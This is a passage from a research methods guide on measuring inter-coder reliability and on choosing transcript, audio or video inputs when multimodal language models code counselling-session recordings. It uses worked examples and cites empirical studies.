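AC1 is an alternative for yes/no and unordered categories. Whether to prefer it is the subject of a long argument.

### The dispute over rare codes

Suppose Anna and Ben code another 200 segments, this time from much more heated sessions. Both say yes to 96, both say no to 96, and each says yes to 4 that the other says no to.

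| | Interruptions rare (16, 4, 4, 176) | Interruptions common (96, 4, 4, 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Kappa | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Alpha | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The coders disagreed eight times in each set, yet kappa and alpha each differ by 0.14 between the sets. Kappa can be unduly low when coders agree almost perfectly, which Gwet describes as a well-documented deficiency in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*. According to *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), kappa and pi are unstable and often hard to interpret because they are sensitive to how common a behaviour is. Alpha is sensitive to this too. Communication researchers usually use alpha and researchers in other fields usually use kappa, but *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) finds that complaints about both have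 multiplied since 2013.

Some of those complaints come from communication researchers. Zhao, Liu and Deng, in *Assumptions Behind Inter-Coder Reliability Indices*, analysed 22 coefficients, 18 of which adjust for chance. Feng and Zhao draw on that work and on later experiments to argue that alpha mostly corrects for the lopsidedness of the data and does not estimate chance agreement at all. Coders should guess more when a task is hard, so chance agreement should rise with difficulty. In a controlled experiment and a simulation, alpha's estimate of chance agreement fell as the task became harder, while AC1's rose.

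The defence of alpha is that reliability should show whether coders can tell the categories apart, and when one category is very common they can agree nearly all the time without doing so. Artstein and Poesio show algebraically that, for a rare category, kappa and pi are close to the proportion of one coder's marked units that the other coder also marked. In the calm sessions Ben confirmed 16 of Anna's 20 interruptions, or 0.80, and in the heated ones he confirmed 96 of 100. Eight disagreements matter much more among twenty interruptions than among a hundred, so the lower coefficient for the calm sessions reflects a real difference in how well the coders recognised interruptions.

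Hayes and Krippendorff also require that a coefficient equal zero when the codes bear no relation to the units. AC1 does not meet this requirement. For the two coders who each say yes to a random tenth of segments, kappa and alpha are about 0, but AC1 is 0.78.

No honest coder behaves like that, as defenders of AC1 can point out. But AC1 estimates guessing from the balance of yeses and noes, which is a doubtful guide to difficulty. The formula treats every answer as a guess in the heated sessions, where the answers split evenly, and 36 per cent of answers as guesses in the calm sessions, though nothing about the recordings suggests that interruptions were harder to hear in the heated ones.

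Krippendorff also argues that data with little variation contain little information about reliability. The 176 segments in which nobody interrupted hardly test whether the coders can recognise an interruption. Feng and Zhao answer that alpha can be low despite high agreement even in data that pass Krippendorff's own test for sufficient information. But the critics have not settled on a replacement. A simulation in *Factors affecting intercoder reliability* favoured Maxwell's RE over alpha, kappa and AC1. For a yes-or-no code, RE is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it equals 0.92 in both tables and does not adjust for the base rate.

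The defence of alpha is more convincing for the counselling study, because the study counts interruptions and errors in recognising them directly affect the result. A researcher who mainly wants to know how many individual codes a second coder would repeat could reasonably prefer percent agreement or AC1. Either way, the team should publish the four numbers in the table so that readers can calculate any of these coefficients. It should also report agreement on yes and on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of shared yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both coders, 32 / 40 = 0.80. Agreement on no, calculated the same way, is 0.98.

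The base rate matters even more if a team deliberately codes extra segments in which the behaviour is likely. The screening tool had flagged half of the 400 reference segments. Suppose that among the flagged segments Anna and Ben both say yes to 90, each says yes to 10 that the other does not, and both say no to 90. Among the unflagged segments, each says yes to two, with no overlap. Kappa for the 400 segments is 0.84 without weighting. When each flagged segment is given a weight of 8 and each unflagged segment a weight of 72, kappa for the whole collection is 0.75. The extra interruptions in the sample made the coding look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

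### Where the thresholds come from

According to ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, Krippendorff advises researchers to aim for an alpha of 1, to rely on data in most cases if alpha is at least 0.800, and to reject data if alpha is below 0.667. Between those values, they may draw tentative conclusions. Anna and Ben's 0.78 is just below 0.800, so it would allow only tentative conclusions.

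Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to Krippendorff's 1980 remark, about practice in content analysis, that correlations between two hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" when reliability is below that level. Random coding errors do obscure real relationships, but this does not show that anything in particular happens at 0.8. Significance also depends on the strength of the relationship and the sample size, so a strong relationship in a large sample can be detected despite much noisier coding, and a weak one in a small sample may be missed even when reliability is well above 0.8. Artstein and Poesio note that Krippendorff called the lower boundary "highly tentative and cautious" and later described even 0.800 as "a pretty low standard".

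Medical researchers often use a more generous scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. It labels values from 0 to 0.2 slight, then fair up to 0.4, moderate up to 0.6, substantial up to 0.8 and almost perfect above that. Anna and Ben's agreement is "substantial" on this scale, but so is a kappa of 0.62, which Krippendorff would not accept even for tentative conclusions. The labels only name ranges of values, so a team should report the number. It should also choose its threshold before it sees the result.

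The threshold should depend on how serious a mistake would be. ATLAS.ti's guide recommends stricter criteria if a result could endanger someone's life. Tossing a coin would give an alpha of about 0, not 0.5 as the same guide suggests. An alpha of 0.5 means that the coders got halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

No agreement threshold can show whether the disagreements are mostly in one direction. Suppose Ben marked all eight segments on which he and Anna disagreed, and Anna marked none of them. Alpha would still be 0.78, but Ben would have found 24 interruptions and Anna 16. Reidsma and Carletta simulated how coders' errors affect computer programs that learn from coded examples. When the simulated coders made random slips, the programs were more accurate than they appeared in testing. When the coders overused one category, the programs could appear more accurate than they were, in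 some cases even with kappa above 0.8. The counselling team's results could also be misleading if Ben's extra interruptions were mainly in one group of counsellors, because they could bias the comparison between the groups. The team should therefore count the disagreements in each direction within each group.

Researchers can derive a threshold from their own study. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, did this for a video task in which evaluators recorded when a person grasped and released rubber blocks. They averaged three experts' timings of 300 events and added errors of different sizes to create 4,900 simulated evaluators. This showed how large the measurement error could be at any given alpha. They then tested newly trained human evaluators. All had an alpha above 0.9, higher than the usual threshold of 0.8, but the threshold from the simulation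 excluded one whose error was relatively large. Alpha probably stayed high despite this error because it measures error relative to the spread of the values, and event times in a long recording are widely spread.

### How precise the coefficient is

Another 200 segments would give a somewhat different kappa. Its standard error, a measure of this variation, is roughly the square root of observed agreement times observed disagreement divided by the number of segments, all divided by one minus chance agreement. For the first table that is

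√(0.96 × 0.04 / 200) / 0.18 = 0.077

An approximate 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.78, from 0.63 to 0.93. The data are therefore compatible with coding that Krippendorff would reject, coding good enough for tentative conclusions, and coding that is comfortably reliable. Reporting only "kappa = 0.78" hides this uncertainty. Adding that the value is significantly above zero does not help, because trained coders with a written codebook should do better than chance, and the researcher needs to know how far they are from perfect agreement.

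This formula is an approximation that works poorly in small samples or near the ends of the scale. *Bootstrapping* avoids the formula. A computer draws 200 segments at random from the original 200, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the coefficient. It repeats this thousands of times, and the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results is the interval. If the sample contains many segments from each session, the computer should draw whole sessions instead, because neighbouring minutes resemble one another.

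Hayes and Krippendorff's program draws pairs of judgements instead of whole units. Their newspaper ratings had an alpha of 0.76, for which the program gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81. It also estimates the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which was 95 per cent for a minimum of 0.80 and about 1 per cent for 0.70. Researchers who had set their threshold at 0.80 would have had good reason to revisit the codebook. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff’s Alpha agreement coefficient*, reports much better intervals from the jackknife, which recalculates the coefficient with one unit left out at a time.

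Rules for sample size differ, mainly in how they account for rare codes. Lombard and colleagues suggest at least 50 units or 10 per cent of the material, and seldom more than 300 units. These limits conflict for the counselling collection, where 10 per cent would be 2,000 segments. Krippendorff's rule depends on the lowest acceptable alpha and the frequency of the codes. The ATLAS.ti guide gives the example of four equally common codes, for which two coders need at least 139 codings if the lowest acceptable alpha is 0.800, and 81 if it is 0.667. For a code that occurs in a tenth of the units, the same formula gives nearly 300. Another rule of thumb in the guide is that each code should occur often enough to produce five agreements by chance. Anna and Ben would agree on yes by chance in one segment in a hundred, so they would need 500 segments.

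The team can also calculate how many segments it needs for the interval it wants. If the proportions in the table stayed the same, about 370 segments would raise the lower limit of the interval above 0.667, and about 1,800 would narrow the interval to ±0.05. But AgreeStat, a company that sells software for these calculations, warns that some patterns of ratings leave kappa-type coefficients with a standard error above 0.3, no matter how large the sample is.

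Feng and Zhao also object that alpha falls as the sample grows, even if everything else stays the same. They are right, but the effect is tiny. Alpha exceeds Scott's pi by (1 − pi)/(2n), where n is the number of units. For 200 segments, this difference is less than 0.001.

### Agreement about when something happened

So far Anna and Ben have only had to say whether each minute contains an interruption. Other studies ask coders to mark when each interruption begins, and two people seldom press a key at the same instant.

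A simple method is to match a mark from one coder with a mark from the other if the two lie within an agreed tolerance, using each mark only once. Suppose Anna marks interruptions at 10.0, 31.2 and 47.5 seconds and Ben at 10.8, 31.5 and 52.0. With a tolerance of one second, they match on two events. Agreement is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of marks, or 4 / 6 = 0.67. The researchers must fix the tolerance in advance, since a tolerance of five seconds would give perfect agreement on the same marks. They should also check how many matches would occur by chance, for example by comparing Anna's marks for one session with Ben's for another.

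*Time-unit kappa* is used for behaviour that has a duration. The researcher divides the recording into seconds, notes whether each coder marked the behaviour as present in each second, and calculates kappa from the resulting table. It works well for long stretches and badly for short ones. If a fifty-minute session has twenty interruptions of two seconds each, and Anna and Ben both find all of them but Ben is always one second late, time-unit kappa is only 0.49. For ten one-minute stretches with the same delay, it is 0.98. The 3,000 seconds are also not independent judgements, so an ordinary standard error makes the result look far too precise.

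Artstein and Poesio describe the same problem in written text. In their example, two coders each divide 50 utterances into two segments, and their boundaries are one utterance apart. Agreement is 0.96 but the coefficient is only 0.65, because an exact-match measure counts a near miss as a complete disagreement. James lists several measures that allow for near misses, including WindowDiff and boundary edit distance.

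Unitizing means marking off the stretches that will receive codes. Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing compares the lengths of the coders' overlapping stretches, in characters of text or seconds of video. In Krippendorff's description for ATLAS.ti, one coefficient measures whether the coders found the same relevant stretches, and another measures whether they gave the same codes to stretches that both had found. A team can then tell whether it needs to rewrite the rule for where an interruption begins or the rule for what counts as one. Gamma, which James also describes, finds the best alignment between the coders' stretches and then calculates agreement on both position and code. There is no standard scale for interpreting gamma, so the team should not apply the 0.800 threshold to it.

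### Segments and session totals

The counselling team will probably compare the number of interruptions per session in the two groups. Coders can agree on that number without agreeing on which minutes contain interruptions. Suppose Anna and Ben each mark five of the fifty segments in a session but have only one in common. Their totals are identical, but kappa for the segments is 0.11. If their totals also match, with similarly little overlap, in a session with two interruptions and another with twelve, the ICC for totals will be close to 1.

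High agreement on totals but low agreement on segments is sometimes harmless. If coders miss interruptions about as often as they wrongly mark them, their errors cancel out in the total. But totals can also agree because both coders are responding to something else. Anna might count overlapping voices while Ben counts changes of subject. Both counts would rise with the amount the counsellor talks, so the ICC would be high even though they had measured different things. Low agreement on segments is a warning that this may have happened.

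Two coders can also agree well on segments but differ in their totals. If Anna marks five segments in a session and Ben marks those five and two more, percent agreement is 0.96 and kappa is 0.81, but Ben's total is 40 per cent higher. If Ben marks two more than Anna in every session, the consistency ICC is 1. The absolute-agreement ICC is about 0.82 when Anna's totals have a standard deviation of three, and lower when her totals vary less.

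The team should therefore report agreement at the level its analysis uses. If it also plans to make claims about individual interruptions, such as whether clients fall silent after them, it should report agreement on segments too. The team can't calculate session totals from 400 segments scattered over 320 sessions, so both coders must also code some whole sessions.

### What to report

In Lombard and colleagues' survey, the 137 articles that mentioned reliability discussed it in four or five sentences on average. Most did not name the coefficient they used. Only 3 per cent named Krippendorff's alpha and 7 per cent Cohen's kappa, while 15 per cent named Holsti's method, a form of percent agreement. The size of the reliability sample was missing from 38 per cent of the articles, and the median in the rest was 79 units. With the proportions in Anna and Ben's table, 79 segments would give an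 interval from 0.54 to the top of the scale. In total, 59 per cent of the articles gave no reliability figure for any individual variable, so readers could not have spotted a badly coded one.

Lombard and colleagues advise against relying on percent agreement alone. They also rule out chi-square and measures such as Pearson's correlation and Cronbach's alpha, which can be high when coders' scores rise and fall together but never match. A paper should state:

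- how the researchers chose the reliability sample, how large it was and how it relates to the full material;
- how many coders took part, whether the researchers were among them, and how much each one coded;
- which coefficient they used and why, with a value for every variable;
- how many hours of training the coders needed, how the researchers resolved disagreements, and where readers can get the codebook.

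They suggest that researchers may accept a variable if it reaches either a moderate value on a strict coefficient or a high value on a lenient one, but this is risky for rare codes. In their own survey, they accepted an alpha of 0.70 or a percent agreement of 0.90. One variable recorded whether an article stated how much training its coders received, and only 9 per cent did. Its alpha was 0.66, but it passed because percent agreement was 0.94. Two coders who each said yes to a random 5 per cent of the units would also pass, with agreement of just over 0.90 and a kappa of 0.

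Better guidelines did not end poor practice. *Mistakes and How to Avoid Mistakes in Using Intercoder Reliability Indices* found persistent misuse over thirty years of studies in two leading communication journals, including coefficients unsuited to the type of data or the number of coders. In more recent advice for language research, James also recommends confidence intervals and an analysis of the pattern of disagreement. The counselling team could cover most of this in a few lines: "Two trained coders, neither of them an author, independently coded 200 randomly selected segments. Both marked an interruption in 16, each alone in 4, and neither in 176 (alpha 0.78; approximate 95% interval 0.63 to 0.93)."

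## Choosing what the model sees and hears

Anna and Ben watched every segment with the sound on. The team can give a model the same video file, a transcript, or a few still pictures with the soundtrack. It has to choose the form of the recording, called the *input route*, before it writes a prompt.

### What each route leaves out

| Input route | What the model receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
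| Transcript | The words, usually from a speech recognition program | Tone, pauses, overlapping speech and everything visible |
| Transcript with on-screen text | The words, plus any writing in the picture | The same, except for captions and slides |
| Still frames with audio | Pictures taken at intervals, and the soundtrack as a separate item | Movement between frames, and the exact match of picture to sound |
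| Native video | A video file that the model's own software samples | Whatever happens between the sampled frames |
| Description first | A text that the model wrote after watching and listening | Anything the description omits |

How much these losses matter depends on the material. On-screen text adds nothing to a film of two people in armchairs, but it can be essential in a lesson with slides. Sixteen evenly spaced frames from a one-minute segment are almost four seconds apart, so a one-second nod has about a one in four chance of being caught in a frame, and a single frame cannot show that the head was moving. If a description says only that the counsellor "responds warmly to the client's worries", the next step cannot determine who was speaking when.

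Giving the model more frames does not reliably help. In *How Do Analytic Design Choices Shape MLLM-Based Detection of Non-Verbal Behaviors*, Zhou, Palaguachi and colleagues tested one open model on ten-second clips of four students around a table. When they went from one frame a second to four, the F1 for hand gestures seen from the front rose from 0.12 to 0.31, but the F1 for leaning forward fell from 0.93 to 0.80. The camera view mattered more. For "looks at the laptop", F1 was between 0.84 and 0.93 from above the table and between 0.17 and 0.30 from the front, where the camera showed faces better than the table. The study covers a single group, which the researchers picked partly because its video was clear. Still, the camera position usually can't be changed after recording, unlike the frame rate.

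### Why a transcript can hide an interruption

Suppose a client says "I told her I couldn't come, because last time she", and the counsellor starts saying "So you were angry with her" at the word "because". The client stops three words later. A speech recognition program may keep only the louder voice where the two overlap and then punctuate what is left. The transcript then shows the client saying "I told her I couldn't come." and the counsellor replying. If a model reads only this transcript and is asked whether the counsellor interrupted, it will answer no, and so would a human coder.

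If the program keeps every word, the client's line breaks off in mid-sentence. That may suggest she was interrupted, but she may only have trailed off. Start and end times for each speaker would show which happened, if the program gets them right.

Transcription systems often make mistakes when people talk over each other. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, one of them a multimodal language model, on 33 hours of conversation with known speakers and timings. Word recognition error rates were 27 to 39 percentage points higher for speech that another voice covered for at least half its length than for speech that nobody talked over. The systems located 40 to 85 per cent of the starts and ends of overlaps to within half a second. They usually detected that someone was talking, but they assigned only 31 to 63 per cent of the overlapped speech to the right person.

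The lost words also tend to come mostly from one speaker. The system in *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) deleted nearly 40 per cent of the words in overlapping stretches of English meetings, and recovered only about 18 per cent of what the speaker it picked up second had said. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) reports that the recogniser typically kept the loudest voice in home recordings of young children. If the counsellor sits nearer the microphone, most of the missing words will be the client's.

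Overall accuracy can be high despite all this. If 6 per cent of one-minute segments contain an interruption, a fifty-minute session has three. Suppose the session runs to 6,000 words and the program loses ten words at each interruption. The transcript is still 99.5 per cent correct, but all three interruptions may be missing. The Greek-English system's developers decided against deploying a fix for overlap partly because only about 3.2 per cent of their meeting audio contained overlapping speech, so even perfect detection would have reduced their total error rate by less than one per cent of its value. Overlap can account for most of the errors in livelier meetings. In *Who Spoke What When?* (2026), 32 per cent of the segments in one collection contained overlap, and they accounted for about 90 per cent of the errors.

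Hearing two people speak at once is not always enough to identify an interruption either. Bradford, Krishnaswamy and Blanchard (2025), in *The Impact of Background Speech on Interruption Detection in Collaborative Groups*, used recordings of ten groups of three people solving a puzzle. Human coders had marked the interruptions. A rule that treated every overlap as an interruption reached an F1 of 0.82, against about 0.57 for random guessing. But it flagged many harmless overlaps and missed 103 interruptions in which only one person was speaking at a time. In one of these, a speaker had paused mid-sentence and somebody else took over.

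The same study gives some support for using transcripts. A classifier trained on the automatically transcribed words scored 0.80, and one trained on features of the sound, such as loudness, scored 0.82. That difference is smaller than the variation from group to group. However, both classifiers were trained on labelled utterances from people doing the same puzzle, while a language model would have only the codebook.

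### Nine routes compared on the same videos

Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, compared input routes directly. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and three collections with human codes:

- 603 TikTok videos from German-language news outlets, coded with a published codebook;
- 400 videos from the platform BitChute, coded for hate and for whether they targeted Black or Jewish people;
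- 650 clips from English-language sitcoms, coded for sarcasm.

Every model received the same codebook instructions by every route, except for the sentence describing the input. The researchers tested four routes besides the five in the table above: the original file at full length, a human transcript of the sitcoms, extracted text (the transcript plus on-screen text) combined with frames and audio, and metadata only. The metadata route included no recording. For a news video, it gave the model only the outlet, the caption and the hashtags. Most of the other routes covered the first two minutes of a video, and the main video routes used sixteen frames.

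They scored the results with *macro-F1*, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Seven of the news codes mainly concern verbal content, such as whether a story focuses on a conflict or the video asks viewers to comment. The average scores for these seven were as follows.

| Model | Metadata only | Extracted text | Frames with audio | Native video | Text and video | Description first |
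|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano Omni | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

With native video, all six models scored between 0.70 and 0.77. With extracted text, they scored between 0.52 and 0.80. Three models did better with text and three with video. Gemma 4 12B scored 0.69 from metadata alone, without any recording, and 0.75 with native video, so the video added only 0.06. Reporting only the 0.75 would overstate how much the video contributed.

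No route was best overall. Across the 78 combinations of model and code in the three collections, extracted text was best in 16, native video in 15 and frames with audio in 14, and no other route was best in more than 10. The route alone explained 4 per cent of the variation in scores. Its interactions with the model and the code explained another 25 per cent, so a route can work well for one model on one code and fail with other models or codes. On the same 400 BitChute videos, all six models did best with input that included text when coding whether a video targeted Black people, but five of the six did best with a video route when coding whether it targeted Jewish people.

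Results were more predictable for codes that plainly need pictures or sound. Frames with audio outperformed extracted text by 0.36 on average for how a video was filmed, such as whether a journalist was constantly in view. The advantage was 0.12 for whether the video used voices other than the journalist's, which is the news code most like "interrupts" because it depends on who is speaking.

The form of the video mattered less. Separate frames and native video gave nearly identical average scores, although scores on individual codes differed by up to 0.15. On a subsample of news videos, doubling the number of frames to 32 changed the average by at most 0.01, and cutting it to four lowered the average by up to 0.04. The original videos did no better than the reduced versions, and two of the models could not process most of the original news and BitChute videos. News clips often repeat the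 same information in speech, headlines and pictures, so these results may not apply to coding a brief gesture in a counselling session.

Giving a model both text and video rarely improved on the better of the two alone. The score changed by between −0.08 and +0.03, with a median change close to zero. Improvement was possible because text and video led to different mistakes. Picking the correct code whenever either input produced it would have gained a median of 0.07, but this requires knowing the right answers. Using both inputs was still the safest single choice. In nine out of ten pairings of model and code, it scored within about 0.10 of the best option, while extracted text could fall short by about 0.31. A team that cannot compare the options could reasonably start with both text and video.

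Agreement with the human codes was weaker than the F1 scores suggest. Two trained coders had tested the news codebook on 51 videos. The next table compares their Krippendorff's alpha with the highest alpha that an automated route reached.

| News code | Two trained coders | Best automated route |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic, foreign or no particular place | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Bad news | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Conflict | 0.84 | 0.76 |
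| Tells how many people are affected | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Asks viewers to interact on TikTok | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Asks viewers to go to another site | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Voices other than the journalist's | 0.95 | 0.71 |

Only one code reached the coders' level. Of 252 alphas across models, routes and codes, 12 per cent reached Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. The comparison is loose. Outside those 51 videos a single person coded each item, so mistakes in the reference codes may have lowered the models' alphas, but choosing the best of many routes after seeing the results raises the figures. All six models are small enough to run on one graphics processor, and larger commercial models may do better.

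### Four checks on an input route

Pipal and colleagues propose four checks, which the counselling team can apply to "interrupts". The first is whether the input still contains what the definition requires, which the team can answer from the codebook before it runs anything. A transcript without timestamps fails this check because the definition depends on whether the counsellor spoke before the client had finished.

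An input can pass that check and still be useless if the model ignores the relevant part of it. Only an experiment can show whether the model uses the sound. The next check is whether the model combines channels, since it might detect that the client has fallen silent but not use her expression. The team can test this by checking whether the combined input does better than its best component. Finally, the team has to check whether the study's results match those from human codes. This needs its own analysis because, in these data, higher macro-F1 did not reliably bring the final estimates closer to the human-coded ones.

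### Testing whether the model uses the sound

A channel-removal test shows whether a model uses part of its input. For the counselling study it would work like this:

1. Take development segments that already have reference codes and include several dozen interruptions.
2. Run the model with the frames and the soundtrack, and save the codes.
3. Run it again with the same frames, codebook and settings but no soundtrack. Change only the sentence that tells the model what it is receiving.
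4. Score both runs against the reference codes, and count how many individual codes changed. Two runs can have the same score but different mistakes.
5. Repeat the first run unchanged, to see how many codes change anyway.
6. Run the model on the soundtrack without the frames.

If removing the sound lowers a model's score, the model was using the sound. For hate, removing it lowered every model's macro-F1 by between 0.10 and 0.21. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the sound or may have found the same information elsewhere. On the seven verbal news codes, removing the sound changed the scores of the two Gemma models by 0.01 or less. But when Gemma 4 12B received only the sound and the metadata, it scored 0.76, against 0.67 from metadata alone. It could use the speech but gained almost nothing from it once it had the pictures. The 0.76 came from putting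 the audio after the written instruction, as the developer recommends. With the audio first, the score was 0.69.

Removing a channel can also help. MiniCPM-o's score for sarcasm rose from 0.40 to 0.52 without the sound.

The team should run the test for each code, because a model can evidently transcribe speech and still miss other sounds that are just as audible. Both Gemma models transcribed English sitcom clips well, getting about one word in nine wrong in the typical clip. But when Pipal and colleagues played them the first thirty seconds of news videos and asked directly whether there was music, the models answered yes for at most 3 per cent. Human coders had marked music in 72 per cent of the full videos. Some of that music may have started later, but Nemotron reported music in 27 per cent of the same openings.

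A model might transcribe a counsellor and client perfectly but fail to detect that they spoke at once. The team should test this by asking the model whether two people are talking at the same time in clips where the answer is known. If the model does badly, the team should try another wording before concluding that it can't do the task. Gemma 4 12B seemed unable to transcribe many of the sitcom clips until the researchers switched to the developer's recommended prompt.

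### Errors in the transcript

For a code that depends on words alone, a transcript may be the best route, but its errors become coding errors. The usual measure is

word error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

If a client says "I did not want to leave" and the program drops "not", the meaning is reversed, and the error rate for that sentence is one in six, or 17 per cent. Writing "yep" for "yup" also counts as one error but doesn't change the meaning. In the study of home recordings, a third of 200 utterances that differed from the human transcript were still accurate enough for many purposes.

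Transcription error rates vary widely across clinical recordings. *Development and validation of large language model rating scales* reports an average of 27 per cent for 342 German therapy sessions. The researchers scored each speaker's words separately, so a correctly recognised word attributed to the wrong speaker would also count as an error. *Depression Detection at the Point of Care* (2026) reports 45 per cent for a sample of primary-care visits. The researchers think that figure overstates the error rate, partly because the human transcripts contained placeholders for names and notes about noises.

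Transcripts with a low error rate can also mislead. *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* reported an average error rate of 9 per cent across its six interviews. In one of them, a patient correctly spelled "radio" backwards as a test of concentration, but the transcript had only three of the five letters. Anyone who relied on the transcript might have concluded that his concentration was impaired.

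It is therefore more useful to judge transcription errors by their effect on the code. In *WER is Unaware* (2025), clinicians compared what a patient had said with the automatic transcript and judged whether the differences would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. The counselling team could have Anna code a sample of segments from corrected transcripts, then code the same segments from the automatic ones some weeks later, and count how many codes change.

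*Wrong speaker labels* are especially damaging for "interrupts", because swapping the labels turns an interruption by the client into one by the counsellor. In *DiaWhisper-DPO*, Li, Barata and colleagues (2026) tested three standard pipelines that work out who spoke when and then assign the roles of clinician and patient. On English interviews recreated with synthetic voices, the pipelines got about 10 per cent of words wrong but assigned the right role to only 46 to 76 per cent of turns. On real Chinese interviews with disguised voices, they assigned the right role to about half of turns. Missed turns counted as wrong. A model the researchers trained for the task reached 97 per cent on the English interviews and 76 per cent on the Chinese ones, but they still recommend that a person check its output.

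He and colleagues also found that systems confuse two speakers more often when their voices are more alike, even if they never talk over each other. If the team recorded the counsellor and client on separate microphones, it can avoid much of this problem by transcribing each channel separately. It has to do this before sending the audio to a system that merges the channels, as Gemini does.

*Invented text* is a different kind of error. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser from OpenAI, sometimes produces a fluent sentence where nobody spoke. Earlier studies summarised in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) found unsupported content in about 1 per cent of Whisper's transcriptions, and found that it produced text for 40 per cent of sound clips without speech. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), two newer recognisers each produced text for 25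 per cent of files that contained only noise. The risk depends heavily on the product. In *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records*, an older Whisper version invented text in 28.5 per cent of records and GPT-4o Transcribe in none.

Counselling sessions contain long silences, and if the speech recogniser invents a sentence during one, a client's pause could be mistaken for an interruption by the counsellor. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that later stages of the process cannot distinguish such a sentence from a real one. The team can test its recogniser beforehand on a few dozen silent stretches.

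The effect of these errors on a language model's codes is hard to predict. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026) compared ratings that models made from human and automatic transcripts. With the automatic transcripts, one model's anxiety ratings correlated slightly more strongly with participants' questionnaire scores (0.50 instead of 0.47), and its depression ratings slightly less strongly. Another model's ratings shifted by up to two points on average. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026), by contrast, all the language models lost about the same amount of accuracy, and giving a model the audio itself recovered part of the loss. That study used synthetic speech and factual questions, so it is weak evidence about therapy sessions, but it is a reason to include direct audio input in the comparison.

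### Speakers whom the software understands less well

Speech recognisers make more transcription errors for some speakers than for others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent, from the US or southern England, with the accent the recognisers handled worst. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points across the sets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of them. In one case, the error rate for an accent rose by 65 points from one system to the next. Comparing with the worst accent makes the gaps larger than a typical speaker would experience, but a team can't assume that a newer recogniser will be fairer.

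Gaps also appear between speakers from the same region. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested four commercial systems on speech from the Pacific Northwest of the United States. The average error rate was 15 per cent for Caucasian American speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers, 21 per cent for Yakama speakers and 23 per cent for ChicanX speakers. Error rates also differed greatly between products, with Amazon's system at 7 to 13 per cent across the four groups and IBM's at 21 to 35 per cent.

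Speech disorders can make a transcript unusable. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight services on people with dysarthria, in which damage to the nervous system impairs the control of speech. The leading services got only 1 to 2 per cent of words wrong for mild cases, but all eight got more than half wrong for severe ones. The four services that were multimodal language models did no better than the conventional recognisers. The study had only eight speakers, two of them mild cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. Whisper invents whole phrases more often when the speaker has aphasia, a language disorder, which is why *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) warns against relying on word error rate alone.

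In the counselling study, this could make counsellors appear to differ when they do not. If those who took the listening course work mostly in a clinic where clients have an accent the recogniser handles badly, their transcripts will lose more of the clients' words and probably more of the interruptions. Sending the sound straight to a multimodal model does not remove the risk, because that model must process the same voices. The team should measure errors separately for each group of speakers.

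### Choosing a route for each code

Suppose the team also wants to code whether the counsellor asks an open question and whether she nods while the client talks. The three codes need different information.

| Code | What the definition requires | Routes to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Asks an open question | The counsellor's words, under the right speaker | Transcript; audio |
| Interrupts | Both voices, their timing, and whether the client had finished | Transcript with times; frames with audio; native video |
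| Nods while the client talks | The counsellor's head over several close frames, and the client's voice | Native video; closely spaced frames with audio |

The team can then choose a route for each code as follows.

1. *List the required information before running any model.* Pipal and colleagues drew up their own list while they were interpreting their results, so it could not serve as a prediction.
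2. *Drop the routes that cannot carry that information.* Keep two or three, and add a run that has the codebook and any background details but no recording.
3. *Check what arrives.* Look at the frames that the software picked, listen to the audio clips, and compare some transcripts with the recordings. Count files that fail as errors. Turn off any mode that lets the model decide for itself which parts of a video to load.
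4. *Compare the routes on the development segments, one code at a time, with the same codebook.* Decide in advance how large a difference would matter. Pipal and colleagues used 0.05 in macro-F1, and 38 per cent of their comparisons with the best route were still inconclusive, though each collection had at least 400 videos. The counselling team should expect ties.
5. *Run the channel-removal test on the leading route.* If "interrupts" scores the same without the sound, find out why before going further.
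6. *Break down the errors by group of speakers.* For "interrupts", also separate segments with overlapping voices from the rest.
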